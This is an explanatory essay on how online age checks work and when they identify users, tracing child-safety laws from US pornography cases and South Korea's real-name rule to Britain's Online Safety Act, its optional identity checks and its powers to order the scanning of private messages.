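# Child safety as the route to age verification and identity requirements in online-safety and AI law

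## How an online age check works, and when it identifies a person

Age assurance is any method of establishing an internet user's age or age range, from a guess to a passport check. Since the 1990s, such checks have entered internet regulation mainly through child-protection laws. Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, counted 25 American states with age-check laws for pornography sites in force in January 2026. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 imposes a similar duty on pornography sites and some social media. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social networks since December 2025, and lawmakers have recently begun to apply age checks to AI chatbots. Supporters see these measures as ordinary child protection, comparable to asking for ID before selling alcohol, while critics see them as a way of making everyone prove who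 they are before using the internet.

An age check determines whether a user is old enough to use a service. An identity requirement obliges users to show who they are, not only how old they are. An age check need not identify the user. Software can estimate from a face that someone is well over 30 without anyone learning their name. A photograph of a passport, however, shows the user's name and other personal details as well as their age.

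Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) describe the usual arrangement on the web in *Age Assurance Online*. When a person opens a site with restricted content, the site redirects the browser to an age verification provider, typically a separate company hired by the site's operator. The provider asks for evidence, evaluates it and sends back a yes or a no, and the browser returns to the site. The provider learns who the user is, or at least what the user looks like, and which site the user wants to enter, while the operator learns only the yes or no. Nothing technical stops the two companies from comparing records afterwards, and the user cannot find out whether they do. Whether a check identifies someone therefore depends on whether the evidence includes a name and whether anyone can link that evidence to the person's online activity.

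The effect of an age check on privacy also depends on how much the service already knows about the user. DraftKings, an American gambling site, already asks customers for their full name, address and birth date, so an age check there reveals little more. Most websites don't ask for any of these details. Rescorla and colleagues point out that the same check is a much larger loss of privacy for someone who expected to read or watch anonymously.

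### What each method reveals

The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box and nobody checks it. The operator may store this claim with an account, but can tie it to a name only if the account already has one. Users give up almost no privacy, but any child who is willing to lie can pass. The Online Safety Act does not count self-declaration as age assurance, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, repeats this in its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025).

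Age verification relies on a reliable record, most directly an identity document. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie or short video, and software compares the two faces to check that the document belongs to the user. The verifier then has the user's name, document number and picture, and usually an address, as well as the birth date it needed. American driving licences also carry much of this information in a barcode, which verifiers compare with the printed text to catch forgeries. Many states omit the optional digital signature that would prove the barcode genuine. Liu and Scheffler report that companies therefore frequently pass doubtful cases to human reviewers, who may look at the document. What happens to the images afterwards depends on the law and the verifier. Eighteen of the 25 states forbid keeping personal information once the check is over,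 and five forbid keeping it at any time. Tennessee requires verifiers to keep at least seven years of "anonymized" records.

Other forms of verification rely on a check that another company has already made. With open banking, the user gives consent and the bank confirms to the site that its customer is over 18. According to Ofcom, the bank doesn't share the customer's birth date or any other information. A credit card can serve as evidence in Britain because issuers must confirm that applicants are adults. The user enters the card details, and a payment processor asks the issuing bank whether the card is valid. Approval counts as proof of age, although it shows only that the user has an adult's card details. Mobile operators can confirm that a customer has removed the child filter that British networks apply by default.

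In all these cases the site does not need the user's name, but the bank or phone company knows it. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* that the company may also learn which services its customer uses and when. A bank might discover, for example, that a customer visits a gambling site.

Age estimation infers age from a physical feature, usually the face. The user looks into a camera, and a model trained on faces of known age returns either an estimate in years or a probability that the person is over the limit. The user does not give a name. But the image may go to a remote server, and a person cannot easily replace their face if the image leaks. Vendors such as Yoti say they delete images at once, but users cannot verify this, which is one reason Lueks and colleagues reject the industry's description of the method as privacy-friendly. Running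 the model on the user's own phone removes most of this risk but gives weaker protection against tampering. Face estimation is the most common method in practice. In the sample of pornography services behind Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), it made up 68% of the checks that British users completed between July and November 2025, while digital identity services made up 2%.

In age inference, which some companies call age prediction, the company deduces a user's age without asking the user for anything. It uses data it already holds, such as how long the account has existed, what the user watches and how the user writes. One variant that Ofcom accepts uses records of where else the user's email address has been used, such as with a mortgage lender. Ofcom classes this as estimation, though it works by deduction from records. The result is attached to the account, and so to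 a name if the account has one. Inference cannot work on a first visit, and it works better the more data a company collects, which gives the company a reason to collect more. Four of the nine social media services that Ofcom examined used inference first and fell back on face scans, documents, cards or email checks when the model's result was uncertain.

The newest arrangement moves the check to the phone, where the operating system or app store sends an app an age bracket, called an age signal. The app's maker receives only a bracket such as "under 13" or "over 18", while Apple or Google holds the evidence for it, which may be a document or only a parent's statement. Digital wallets can go further with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement such as "over 18" is true without revealing anything else.

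Whatever the method, someone usually stores the result of an age check. A site may mark an account as verified or leave a token in the browser that lasts 30 days. Liu and Scheffler call this device-binding, because later visits depend on the device or account rather than the person. It spares users repeated checks, but it also lets a child in on a parent's logged-in laptop. To prevent this, a service has to check again who is using the device, normally by scanning their face, so stricter rules against borrowing mean collecting more biometric data. On sites without accounts, private browsing deletes the token. Lueks and colleagues expect these sites to encourage visitors to open accounts so that they only have to prove their age once. Although no law requires it, a visitor to a pornography site who used to leave little trace would then have an account there.

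### Why a rule about children reaches adults

A website that must exclude children, or show them something different, has to check every visitor's age because it does not know which visitors are children. Anyone whose age it cannot establish is treated as a child for the time being. Ofcom explicitly requires social networks that use age inference to protect every user whom their model has not classified as an adult, including users who have declared themselves over 18. If the age limit is 16, a 17-year-old also has to prove eligibility, often without any government document.

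Operators can reduce the number of users they check. Five of the social media services in Ofcom's sample checked age only when a user tried to open restricted content, so only a small proportion of their users completed a check. An operator can also give everyone the child's version, which British data protection rules allow for some features. Adults then avoid the check but lose access to the adult version.

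Parental controls impose nothing on other people, because a parent simply sets up the child's phone as a child's phone. Lueks and colleagues rank this option first for that reason, but concede that it protects only children whose parents use it. They cite a survey in which about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's smartphones. Parental controls also give a website's operator no assurance that anyone has assessed a visitor's age. Lueks and colleagues conclude that parental controls alone cannot satisfy criminal laws that forbid supplying pornography to minors.

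Errors in age estimation can lead a service to ask many adults for documents, even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 (10%) are minors. It scans every face and asks for documents from anyone the software flags as possibly under 18. If the software flags 98% of the minors and 8% of the adults, 2,000 minors pass without a document request, and 72,000 of the 900,000 adults receive one. Those adults make up 42% of the 170,000 people asked for documents.

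The operator can make the software stricter or more lenient by raising or lowering the threshold, the estimated age below which it flags a user. The outer rows of the table below are also hypothetical.

| Threshold | Minors flagged | Minors who pass | Adults flagged | Adults asked for documents | Adults' share of those asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 10,000 | 2% | 18,000 | 17% |
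| Middle | 98% | 2,000 | 8% | 72,000 | 42% |
| Strict | 99.5% | 500 | 20% | 180,000 | 64% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting stops 8,000 more minors and requires documents from 54,000 more adults, about seven for each additional minor. Moving from the middle to the strict setting stops only 1,500 more minors and requires documents from 72 more adults for each one. The results also depend on the share of users who are minors. If only 2% of the million were minors, the middle setting would require documents from 98,000 people, 80% of them adults. Better software reduces the number of adults asked for documents per minor stopped, but somebody still has to choose how strict to make the check. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no technically feasible system could keep out all minors without also blocking large numbers of adults.

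Ofcom, the British regulator, favours strictness. It tells pornography services that use age estimation to set a "challenge age" above the legal one, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are 18. In Ofcom's example, testing shows a significant risk that the software will misjudge a 17-year-old by seven years, so the service adds a buffer of eight years and sends everyone who appears younger than 25 to a second, more accurate method. Much of the population between 18 and 25 may therefore have to show a document, even though a 40-year-old can pass with a face scan that does not identify them.

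Real results suggest that age checks flag many users. Across the services Ofcom sampled, excluding the social networks that relied on inference, an average of 57.8% of users who completed a check between July and November 2025 were classed as adults or as above the challenge age. The rest presumably include both children and adults whom the method could not clear, and Ofcom could not tell how many later passed another way. Some adults will refuse to be checked. In a 2025 British poll cited by Lueks and colleagues, large majorities favoured age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age for social media and 19% for a dating service.

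### Three readings of the charge

One accusation that Liu and Scheffler record against American age verification laws is that they serve as "a vehicle for surveillance". Opponents of the laws are accused of promoting harm to children. People who say that child safety is a vehicle for identity rules may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence: that child safety is a pretext, that the checks will later be used for other purposes, or that identification follows as a side effect.

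Child safety is a pretext if the promoters of these laws want identification and use children to get it. Evidence for this would include internal papers or public remarks in which sponsors name identification as their aim, a law that insists on documents where an age bracket would do, or sponsors' rejection of an anonymous method that works equally well. A company's lobbying for a rule and then profiting from it is weaker evidence, since a firm can profit from a law that its sponsors sincerely supported. Bans on keeping data count against a pretext, as does a sponsor's willingness to accept less intrusive methods once they exist. The American state laws provide evidence on both sides. Sixteen of the 25 list physical identity documents as an accepted method, and all but Virginia's contain some privacy requirement.

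Even when lawmakers sincerely intend to protect children, later officials or companies can use age-check systems for other purposes. Apthorpe, Frischmann and Shvartzshnaider, who survey the legal and technical debate, report widespread concern that such technology "will inevitably be abused and misused". In March 2026 a coalition of security and privacy researchers called for a moratorium on age-assurance mandates and warned of a global infrastructure for surveillance and censorship, as the regulatory news service MLex reported in *Researchers urge moratorium on online age checks; warn of censorship, surveillance risks* (2026). A day later the industry's trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA, 2026), objected that the researchers' letter, which had over 400 signatories, judged all age assurance by its worst designs, which are centralised and rely heavily on identity.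 The objection is fair about what engineers can build but less persuasive about what people use, because in January 2026 Rescorla and colleagues found that the most private designs were possible but not widely deployed.

Lueks and colleagues argue that any tool able to verify age online could be repurposed to verify residence status, gender or nationality. This holds for documents and for wallets that store several facts about a person. It fits a face estimator poorly, since the estimator returns only an age, although a store of face images could be repurposed. Evidence of such reuse would require a dated case in which somebody applied a system, database or legal power created for children to a different purpose. Using an age check to sort visitors by nationality would qualify, but the spread of age checks from pornography to social media does not by itself, because the purpose is still to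 protect children. Deletion rules that companies obey, and credentials that carry only an age, would be evidence against expecting reuse. A few years without reuse would be weaker evidence, because new uses take time to appear.

An age check may also end up identifying people even though nobody ever wanted it to. If a law makes companies liable for letting children in but leaves the method to them, a cautious company will ask for the strongest proof it can get. Liu and Scheffler describe these conditions in the United States, where most statutes require "reasonable" verification without specifying how many errors are tolerable, which shifts the legal risk onto platforms and their vendors. The EU's Digital Services Act does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, but Lueks and colleagues judge that keeping minors away from high-risk content almost inevitably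 requires verifying an identity or some attribute of it. In *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), the British regulator Ofcom tells companies that safety and data protection duties are equally mandatory and not a trade-off.

The side-effect reading would gain support if companies asked for documents under a law that doesn't mention them, especially if the requests increased with the size of the fines. It would lose support if a statute explicitly required identification, or if companies identified users where they faced no liability. The strongest test would be for a legislature to name an anonymous method and promise not to punish companies that use it properly. Companies should then stop asking for documents if fear of liability was the reason they asked, whereas the promoters of identification should oppose the promise if identification was their aim.

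## First attempts at online age and identity rules, 1996–2019

### American pornography laws and the case for filters

American law had an age rule for pornography before the web existed. In October 1965, a Long Island shop owner twice sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. New York prosecuted him under a statute that made it a crime to knowingly sell material "harmful to minors" to anyone under 17, although adults could lawfully buy the same magazines. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction and held that a state may define obscenity more broadly for children than for adults. The Court cited the state's interests in protecting children's welfare and in supporting parents, who remained free to buy the magazines for their children. The justices doubted that science had established the harm New York's legislature described, but they upheld the law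 because the legislature's belief in that harm was not irrational.

The statute excused a seller who made an honest mistake after a reasonable attempt to learn the buyer's age, but it didn't define "reasonable". By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, New York had replaced this with a stricter defence. The seller now needed good reason to think the buyer was 17, and the buyer had to have shown a draft card, driving licence, birth certificate or similar document. The law thus introduced document checks as a way to protect sellers from prosecution. In a shop, this caused adults little inconvenience, because a clerk could see that most of them were grown up and returned the card to those who had to show one.

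Congress took a similar approach to the internet in the Communications Decency Act of 1996 (CDA). The act made it punishable by up to two years in prison to knowingly send "indecent" messages to under-18s, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where they could see it. Anyone who restricted access by requiring a verified credit card or an adult identification number had a defence. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the aim of protecting children but struck down both provisions, leaving only a ban on obscene messages in force.

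The weakness of the available age checks was central to that decision. The trial court had found no effective way to determine a user's age in email, newsgroups or chat rooms. A website could ask for a credit card, but verifying one required a purchase or a fee to a verification agency, and the cost would have forced many non-commercial sites to close. Adults without cards would have lost access to sites that required them. The government also offered no evidence that people who entered card numbers would be over 18.

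Without a workable age check, a rule meant to protect children also restricted what adults could say to each other. Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* reprints a passage about a hypothetical chat group of 100 people. If a speaker knows that one member is a minor, posting an indecent message to the group is a crime, even though the other 99 have a right to read it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, saw the act as an attempt to create "adult zones" online and thought a better-designed law of this kind could be constitutional.

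Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act of 1998 (COPA). The Department of Justice's final appeal, *Mukasey v. ACLU* (2008), explains how the new law answered the Court's objections. COPA applied only to the web, where age checks were feasible, and only to people who published for profit. It used a version of the *Ginsberg* definition of harmful material. Violators faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison. They had a defence if they had required a credit card, a debit account, an adult access code or "a digital certificate that verifies age", or had taken any other reasonable and feasible measure. A certificate that proved only age would have sufficed, so the law did not require users to give their names.

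Publishers and civil liberties groups sued before the law took effect, and a federal judge blocked it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the block by five votes to four in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). The majority applied strict scrutiny, under which the government had to prove that no less restrictive measure would protect children equally well. As a less restrictive measure, the challengers proposed filtering software, which parents install on a home computer to block sexual material.

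The majority considered filters less restrictive because they block material on the receiving computer rather than at the source. An adult without children does not need a filter, and a parent can switch it off, so neither has to give a name or card number to read something lawful. Encouraging filters also does not make it a crime to publish anything. Under COPA, by contrast, a publisher who checked ages could still be prosecuted and would then have to prove the defence in court. The majority feared that some publishers would censor themselves to avoid that risk.

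Filters also seemed likely to work better. They could block foreign sites, which held 40% of the harmful material by one witness's estimate, and they could cover email. A commission that Congress had set up in COPA had scored the options for effectiveness, giving 7.4 to filters run on a provider's servers, 6.5 to filters on the user's computer, 5.9 to adult identification services and 5.5 to credit card checks.

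The government objected that Congress could not force parents to use filters. The majority replied that Congress could encourage parents to use them, and that courts should not assume parents would fail to act. But the majority acknowledged a serious gap in the evidence about how well filters worked, and sent the case back for trial. In 2007 the trial judge found filters less restrictive and more effective than COPA. The Department of Justice complained that the judge had not considered how many parents did not use filters. This complaint had some merit, since a filter protects only the children whose parents use it.

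The trial judge found that no product reliably established a web user's age. Card companies' rules prohibited websites from treating a card as proof of age, and a child could defeat a check against public records by entering a parent's name and address. An appeals court had earlier concluded that many adults would avoid sensitive material if they had to identify themselves. It contrasted COPA with the "blinder racks" in shops, which hide magazine covers from children but let adults remain anonymous.

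COPA did not reach foreign sites, which made up about half of all sexually explicit sites by the time of the trial. In 2008 the appeals court wrote that this gap might suggest Congress had an ulterior purpose, but thought it more likely that Congress had left those sites out because enforcing the law abroad was impractical. The court did not decide the point, and it did not suggest that the purpose was to identify internet users.

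According to Media Coalition's *ACLU v. Mukasey*, the Supreme Court refused the government's last appeal on 21 January 2009. COPA never took effect, so we don't know which of its defences publishers would have chosen. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Court judged a Texas age-check law by a test that was easier for the law to pass.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea went further than the United States and required people to identify themselves before posting on large websites. The main reason was online abuse, not child safety. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an English translation of the court's 2012 ruling, describes incidents around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed people's identities or viciously attacked them. Parliament adopted the rule in January 2007,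 hoping that people who knew they could be traced would write more carefully and that victims could find out whom to sue.

A poster could still use a pseudonym, but the website had to verify the poster's identity. The law allowed checks by fax, in person or through government-approved digital certificates, but sites seldom used these. They usually relied on credit-rating agencies, which matched a user's name with a national identity number (the resident registration number), a phone number or a card number. The site had to keep the identity data until six months after the post came down, so it might keep the data forever if nobody deleted the post. *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023), by the Korean digital rights group Open Net, adds that investigators could obtain the data on request.

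The rule initially covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of service, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 in 2008 to 153 in 2009. A site that defied an order to comply could be fined up to 30 million won.

Large stores of identity data were a target for hackers. In July 2011 hackers stole the records of about 35 million users of the South Korean portal Nate and social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The records included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers, which people could not change as easily as a password. Korean companies had collected these numbers before 2007, so the real-name rule was not the only reason the data existed. But the rule required large websites to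 hold identity data they might otherwise have deleted or never requested.

Research submitted by the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator defending the rule, contained no evidence that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly. The court gave no percentages, so there may have been a small decrease. Abusive posters could also use sites that the rule did not cover. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012), Facebook and Twitter were exempt. YouTube avoided the rule in 2009 by disabling uploads for users whose country setting was Korea.

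An online newspaper and three people who had been unable to comment anonymously challenged the real-name rule, and on 23 August 2012 the court unanimously struck it down. Like the American majority in *Ashcroft*, the court asked whether a measure that burdened fewer people would do. Police could often trace an offender through an internet address, websites could remove or block unlawful posts, and victims could sue. In the court's view, the real-name rule treated every citizen as a potential wrongdoer and discouraged lawful criticism by people who feared punishment. It also shut out foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no resident registration number.

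The judges also warned of data leaks, and of a significant risk that law enforcement requests would lead to the data being used for purposes other than the one for which sites had collected it. The ruling left some real-name rules in place. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that the court later upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions.

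### The night-time gaming curfew

South Korea's gaming curfew, by contrast, was a child-protection law. From November 2011, it barred online game companies from letting anyone under 16 play between midnight and 6 a.m. Its supporters wanted to reduce compulsive gaming and give children more sleep.

Korea's resident registration numbers made the curfew easy to impose. The first six digits are the holder's date of birth, so a company that had a player's number also knew the player's age. The state was using an existing identity system to enforce a rule for children, whereas critics of child-safety laws usually fear that governments will turn age checks into identity checks. A child who knew a parent's number could easily evade the curfew by playing as the parent.

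The Constitutional Court upheld the curfew in 2014, but it became less useful as children moved from computer games to phone games, which it largely did not cover. In 2021 the curfew, which applied only to under-16s, helped to exclude 18-year-olds from *Minecraft*, a building game popular with children, at all hours. Microsoft, the game's owner, began to require its own accounts for the main computer version. It had limited the relevant accounts in Korea to people aged 19 and over, which spared it from building a separate system to block younger players at midnight.

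After a public outcry, the government announced in August 2021 that it would abolish the curfew, which ended in January 2022. It kept a scheme that let families ask game companies to block a child's account at hours the family chose. This left the decision to parents, much as American courts had wanted to do with filters.

### Britain's abandoned pornography checks

Britain's first scheme failed without a court ruling against it. Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography sites to verify that British visitors were at least 18. The government chose the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives films their age ratings, as the regulator. Sites that refused could be fined up to £250,000 or 5% of turnover. The regulator could also have internet providers block them and put pressure on the payment and advertising companies that served them.

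The act did not require a particular method of checking age. MindGeek, which then owned Pornhub, developed a service called AgeID that would let users prove their age once and then log in to many sites. The BBFC also proposed a voucher that adults could buy in a shop. The shopkeeper would check the buyer's age, as for alcohol, and the buyer would enter the voucher's code online without giving a name. The BBFC's support for vouchers counts against the idea that the scheme was a pretext for identification, although sites did not have to offer them.

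Privacy campaigners worried most about a database linking people's identities to the pornography they watched. A leak could expose users to blackmail or reveal their sexuality. The act set no privacy standard specific to age checks, leaving the matter to general data protection law, and the BBFC's privacy certificate for verification companies was voluntary. Critics also objected that AgeID would give the largest pornography company control over how people reached its competitors. Others pointed out that users could bypass the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which would make them appear to be in another country.

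The government postponed the scheme several times. It set a start date of 15 July 2019, but in June it announced that it had failed to notify the European Commission of the rules as required and needed about six more months. On 16 October the culture secretary, Nicky Morgan, abandoned the plan and said the government would pursue the same aim through its wider proposals on online harms. Privacy objections had contributed to the controversy but were not the official reason for dropping the plan.

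By then verification companies had invested in a market they expected the law to create. Several sued in January 2020 for about £3 million in damages, arguing that the act allowed ministers to delay the scheme but not to cancel it. Parliament repealed Part 3 in the Online Safety Act 2023, which brought back age checks for pornography under a different regulator.

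## Age checks, identity options and message scanning in Britain's Online Safety Act, 2019–2023

### From white paper to Act

The Online Harms White Paper, published in April 2019, had set out the wider plans for legislation that Nicky Morgan preferred to the pornography scheme. It proposed a duty of care, meaning a legal duty on online companies to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to their users, from child abuse and terrorism to harassment and disinformation. In it, the government promised that any requirement to scan for illegal material would not apply to private channels. The *Online Safety Act 2023*, which became law on 26 October 2023, contains compulsory age checks, an optional identity check for adults and a power to order the scanning of private messages.

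Much of the pressure for a law came from bereaved parents. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. In January 2019 her father, Ian Russell, said publicly that Instagram had helped to kill her by showing her material about suicide and self-harm. A coroner concluded in September 2022 that what she had seen had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way. The NSPCC, Britain's largest child-protection charity, had campaigned for a duty of care since before the white paper.

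Ministers dropped the promise about private channels in December 2020, when they also chose Ofcom as the regulator. They argued that abusers groom children and exchange images in private messages, which Facebook was planning to encrypt. The draft bill of May 2021 included the scanning power but covered only search engines and sites where users post material, so a pornography site could have escaped it by removing its upload and comment functions. After objections from charities and a parliamentary committee, ministers extended the bill to all commercial pornography sites in February 2022.

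In November 2022, after complaints about free speech, the government removed duties on legal material harmful to adults. This made age more important, because the remaining rules on legal but harmful material applied only to children. In summer 2023, members of the House of Lords who had campaigned for stricter age checks persuaded ministers to require "highly effective" ones.

| Provision | When it entered | Main argument |
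|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect children from harmful material | White paper, April 2019 | Child safety |
| Scanning of public posts | White paper, April 2019 | Child abuse and terrorism |
| Scanning of private messages | Government response, December 2020 | Child abuse |
| Age checks on all commercial pornography sites | Announcement, February 2022 | Child safety |
| Optional identity check for adults | Announcement, February 2022 | Anonymous abuse |
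| Duty to prevent fraudulent advertising | Announcement, March 2022 | Fraud |
| "Highly effective" standard for age checks | Lords amendments, summer 2023 | Child safety |

The fraud duty requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep out fraudulent paid advertisements, but not to check the age or identity of people who read them.

### Who has to check ages

A company that runs a search engine or a service carrying users' posts must first assess whether children are likely to use it. The company may conclude that children cannot get in only if it uses age checks that normally keep them out. If children can get in, it must consider whether a significant number of them use the service, or whether the service is of a kind likely to attract a significant number. A number can be significant in proportion to the service's British audience, so a small site can qualify. The company must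 repeat the assessment at least once a year. If it skips the first one, the Act treats its service as likely to be used by children.

A forum for tax accountants can presumably avoid age checks by showing that it attracts few children. A service with broad appeal must either accept the children's duties or check everyone's age before giving them access.

Under the Act's child safety duties, a service that hosts user posts must prevent children of any age from encountering pornography and material that encourages or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If it allows such material, it must use an age check that is "highly effective" at determining whether a particular user is a child. The Act sets no percentage for "highly effective" and leaves the detail to Ofcom. It defines age estimation broadly, as any measure designed to estimate an age or age range, so Ofcom can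 accept methods that infer age from email records.

A company that bans one of these kinds of material for everyone is exempt from the duty to check ages for that material, although it must still have reasonable systems for keeping it away from children. Platforms can therefore avoid checking adults' ages by removing material that adults may lawfully see. For bullying, violent content and dangerous stunts, the Act requires companies to protect the age groups at risk and mentions age checks only as one possible measure.

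Companies that publish pornography themselves, rather than hosting what users upload, have a separate duty to use highly effective checks so that children are "not normally able" to encounter the material. They cannot avoid this duty by showing that few children visit. They must also keep a written record of which method they use and how they considered users' privacy when choosing it, and publish a summary. The 2017 pornography scheme had no comparable requirement.

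The bill ministers introduced in March 2022 mentioned age verification in the pornography publishers' duty only as an example of how to comply. The Lords amendments made age checks compulsory but also allowed age estimation, so a publisher can comply without learning anyone's name. Ministers did not insist on identity documents at this point, as they could have if they had wanted names.

The penalties still give companies a reason for caution. Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's guide, puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act reduces this risk for services with user posts by treating a company as compliant if it follows the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice. Full protection of this kind would test whether fear of liability leads companies to demand documents, but the Act's protection is incomplete because a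 company that chooses face estimation still has to show that its own version works well enough.

### The optional identity check

The identity provision came from a different campaign. In July 2021, social media users racially abused three Black England footballers who had missed penalties in the European Championship final. Nearly 700,000 people signed a petition to make verified identification compulsory for a social media account. The television personality Katie Price, whose disabled son had been a target of abuse, started the petition. The government refused, saying a compulsory check would harm people who depend on anonymity, such as whistleblowers and victims of domestic violence. In February 2022 it offered a voluntary check instead.

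Section 64 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the largest platforms, called Category 1 services, to offer every adult user in Britain the option of verifying their identity. The process "may be of any kind" and need not involve documents. Ofcom's guidance must take particular account of whether vulnerable adults could use it. Another section requires platforms to let adults stop unverified users from interacting with their posts and reduce how much of those users' content they see. A person who declines to be verified may keep an account and use a pseudonym, but will reach a smaller audience if many others turn on the filter. The Act also allows platforms to require identification from everyone, since they must offer the option only if they don't already require it.

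There was little evidence that the check would reduce abuse. Twitter reported in August 2021 that it could identify the owners of 99% of the accounts it had permanently suspended over abuse during the tournament. This suggests, as the South Korean regulator's research had, that many people post abuse even when they can be traced. But the owners did not necessarily post under their real names, so the figure does not rule out an effect from visible verification.

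The identity provision, the one most directly concerned with who people are, has moved more slowly than the provisions justified by child safety. Ofcom published its register of the largest services only in July 2026, "after extensive delay" according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. It then consulted on how platforms should offer verification, in *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026). According to SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026), the draft rules would apply to platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, and Ofcom plans to make its final decisions in 2027. The same platforms have already had to introduce age checks to protect children.

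### The power to order message scanning

Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom to issue a technology notice, which orders a company to use approved software to find and remove illegal material. A notice about terrorism can cover only content that users share publicly. Tackling child sexual abuse is the only ground on which a notice can also cover private messages.

Ofcom must complete several steps before it can issue a notice:

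1. Ofcom advises the government on minimum standards of accuracy, and the government approves and publishes them.
2. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits a tool that meets the standards.
3. An independent expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person", reports on the service concerned.
4. Ofcom warns the company and gives it time to respond.
5. Ofcom decides whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. It must consider how common the material is on the service, the risks to privacy, free expression and journalists' sources, and whether a less intrusive measure would achieve much of the same result.

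A notice can last up to three years, and the company may appeal against it. The company must also make any changes to the service's design that the software needs to work.

That last requirement brought the power into conflict with end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's device holds the key to unscramble it, so the company cannot read messages or scan their contents on its servers. To comply, it could abandon the encryption or check images on the user's phone before the app encrypts them, which is called client-side scanning. Signal said in early 2023 that it would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption, and WhatsApp said it would refuse to comply.

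Ministers tried to calm the dispute on 6 September 2023, near the end of the bill's passage. Lord Parkinson, the minister handling it in the Lords, said that Ofcom could issue a notice only where technically feasible and where an accredited tool existed. Newspapers reported a retreat, but the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, denied that anything had changed. She was right about the wording of the power, which the government had not amended.

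Parkinson's assurance holds for orders to use an existing tool, because Ofcom cannot order the use of software that nobody has accredited. But in July 2022 the government had added a second kind of notice for cases where no suitable tool is available. It requires a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a tool for detecting child abuse. Baroness Lloyd, a later minister, confirmed in a November 2025 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025), that Ofcom can direct a company to make such efforts where no solution exists for its service.

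The safeguards are also weaker for a best-endeavours notice. The Act removes privacy, free expression, journalism and less intrusive alternatives from the list of matters that Ofcom must particularly consider. The notice must still be necessary and proportionate, and Ofcom remains bound by human rights law, so it could hardly ignore privacy. The omission is easier to defend if the company only has to do research, since no one's messages are scanned at that stage, than if the research leads to a scanner that a later notice puts into use. However, Ofcom would have to particularly consider the omitted matters before ordering the use of a specified tool.

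Ofcom had been unable to use the power by the end of 2025. Its annual report on technology notices (Ofcom, 2026) described this part of the law as "not active" because the accuracy standards were unfinished. More than 800 people and organisations had answered Ofcom's consultation, 782 of them through a campaign for encryption by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September 2026. Ofcom had advised that accreditation should rely on audits and, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), had rejected mandatory independent testing.

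Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools by mid-November 2026. Rules Ofcom completed that month require large platforms to look for previously unknown abuse images, but only in content shared publicly. Ofcom said it had no power under the Act to regulate devices, but it did not rule out client-side scanning by an app and left that question to the technology notice. Platforms may judge an encrypted group chat by its name-plate information, such as its picture and description, or by coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom conceded that this could interfere significantly with privacy.

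The European Union has moved further from scanning encrypted messages. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation, which opponents call Chat Control, that would have let authorities order scanning even on encrypted services. It would also have required messaging services with a grooming risk to check users' ages. Negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), but still disagree about what companies may scan voluntarily. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament wants scanning limited to particular users and approved by a judge, which the Commission and national governments oppose. The campaigner and former MEP Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*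 that nearly 600 scientists called on the EU on 1 December 2026 to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The next negotiating round was due on 8 December. An interim law adopted in July lets companies scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

### The charities' case and the privacy groups' case

Children's charities argued that companies had already had the chance to act voluntarily. Most large social networks set a minimum age of 13 and enforced it by asking for a birth date. Ofcom research published in October 2022 found that a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account registered with an adult's age. A platform that shows adults different material cannot protect a 12-year-old who is registered as 20. British police recorded more than 34,000 online grooming offences in the six years before the Act passed, according to the NSPCC, though better reporting accounts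 for part of any rise in such figures.

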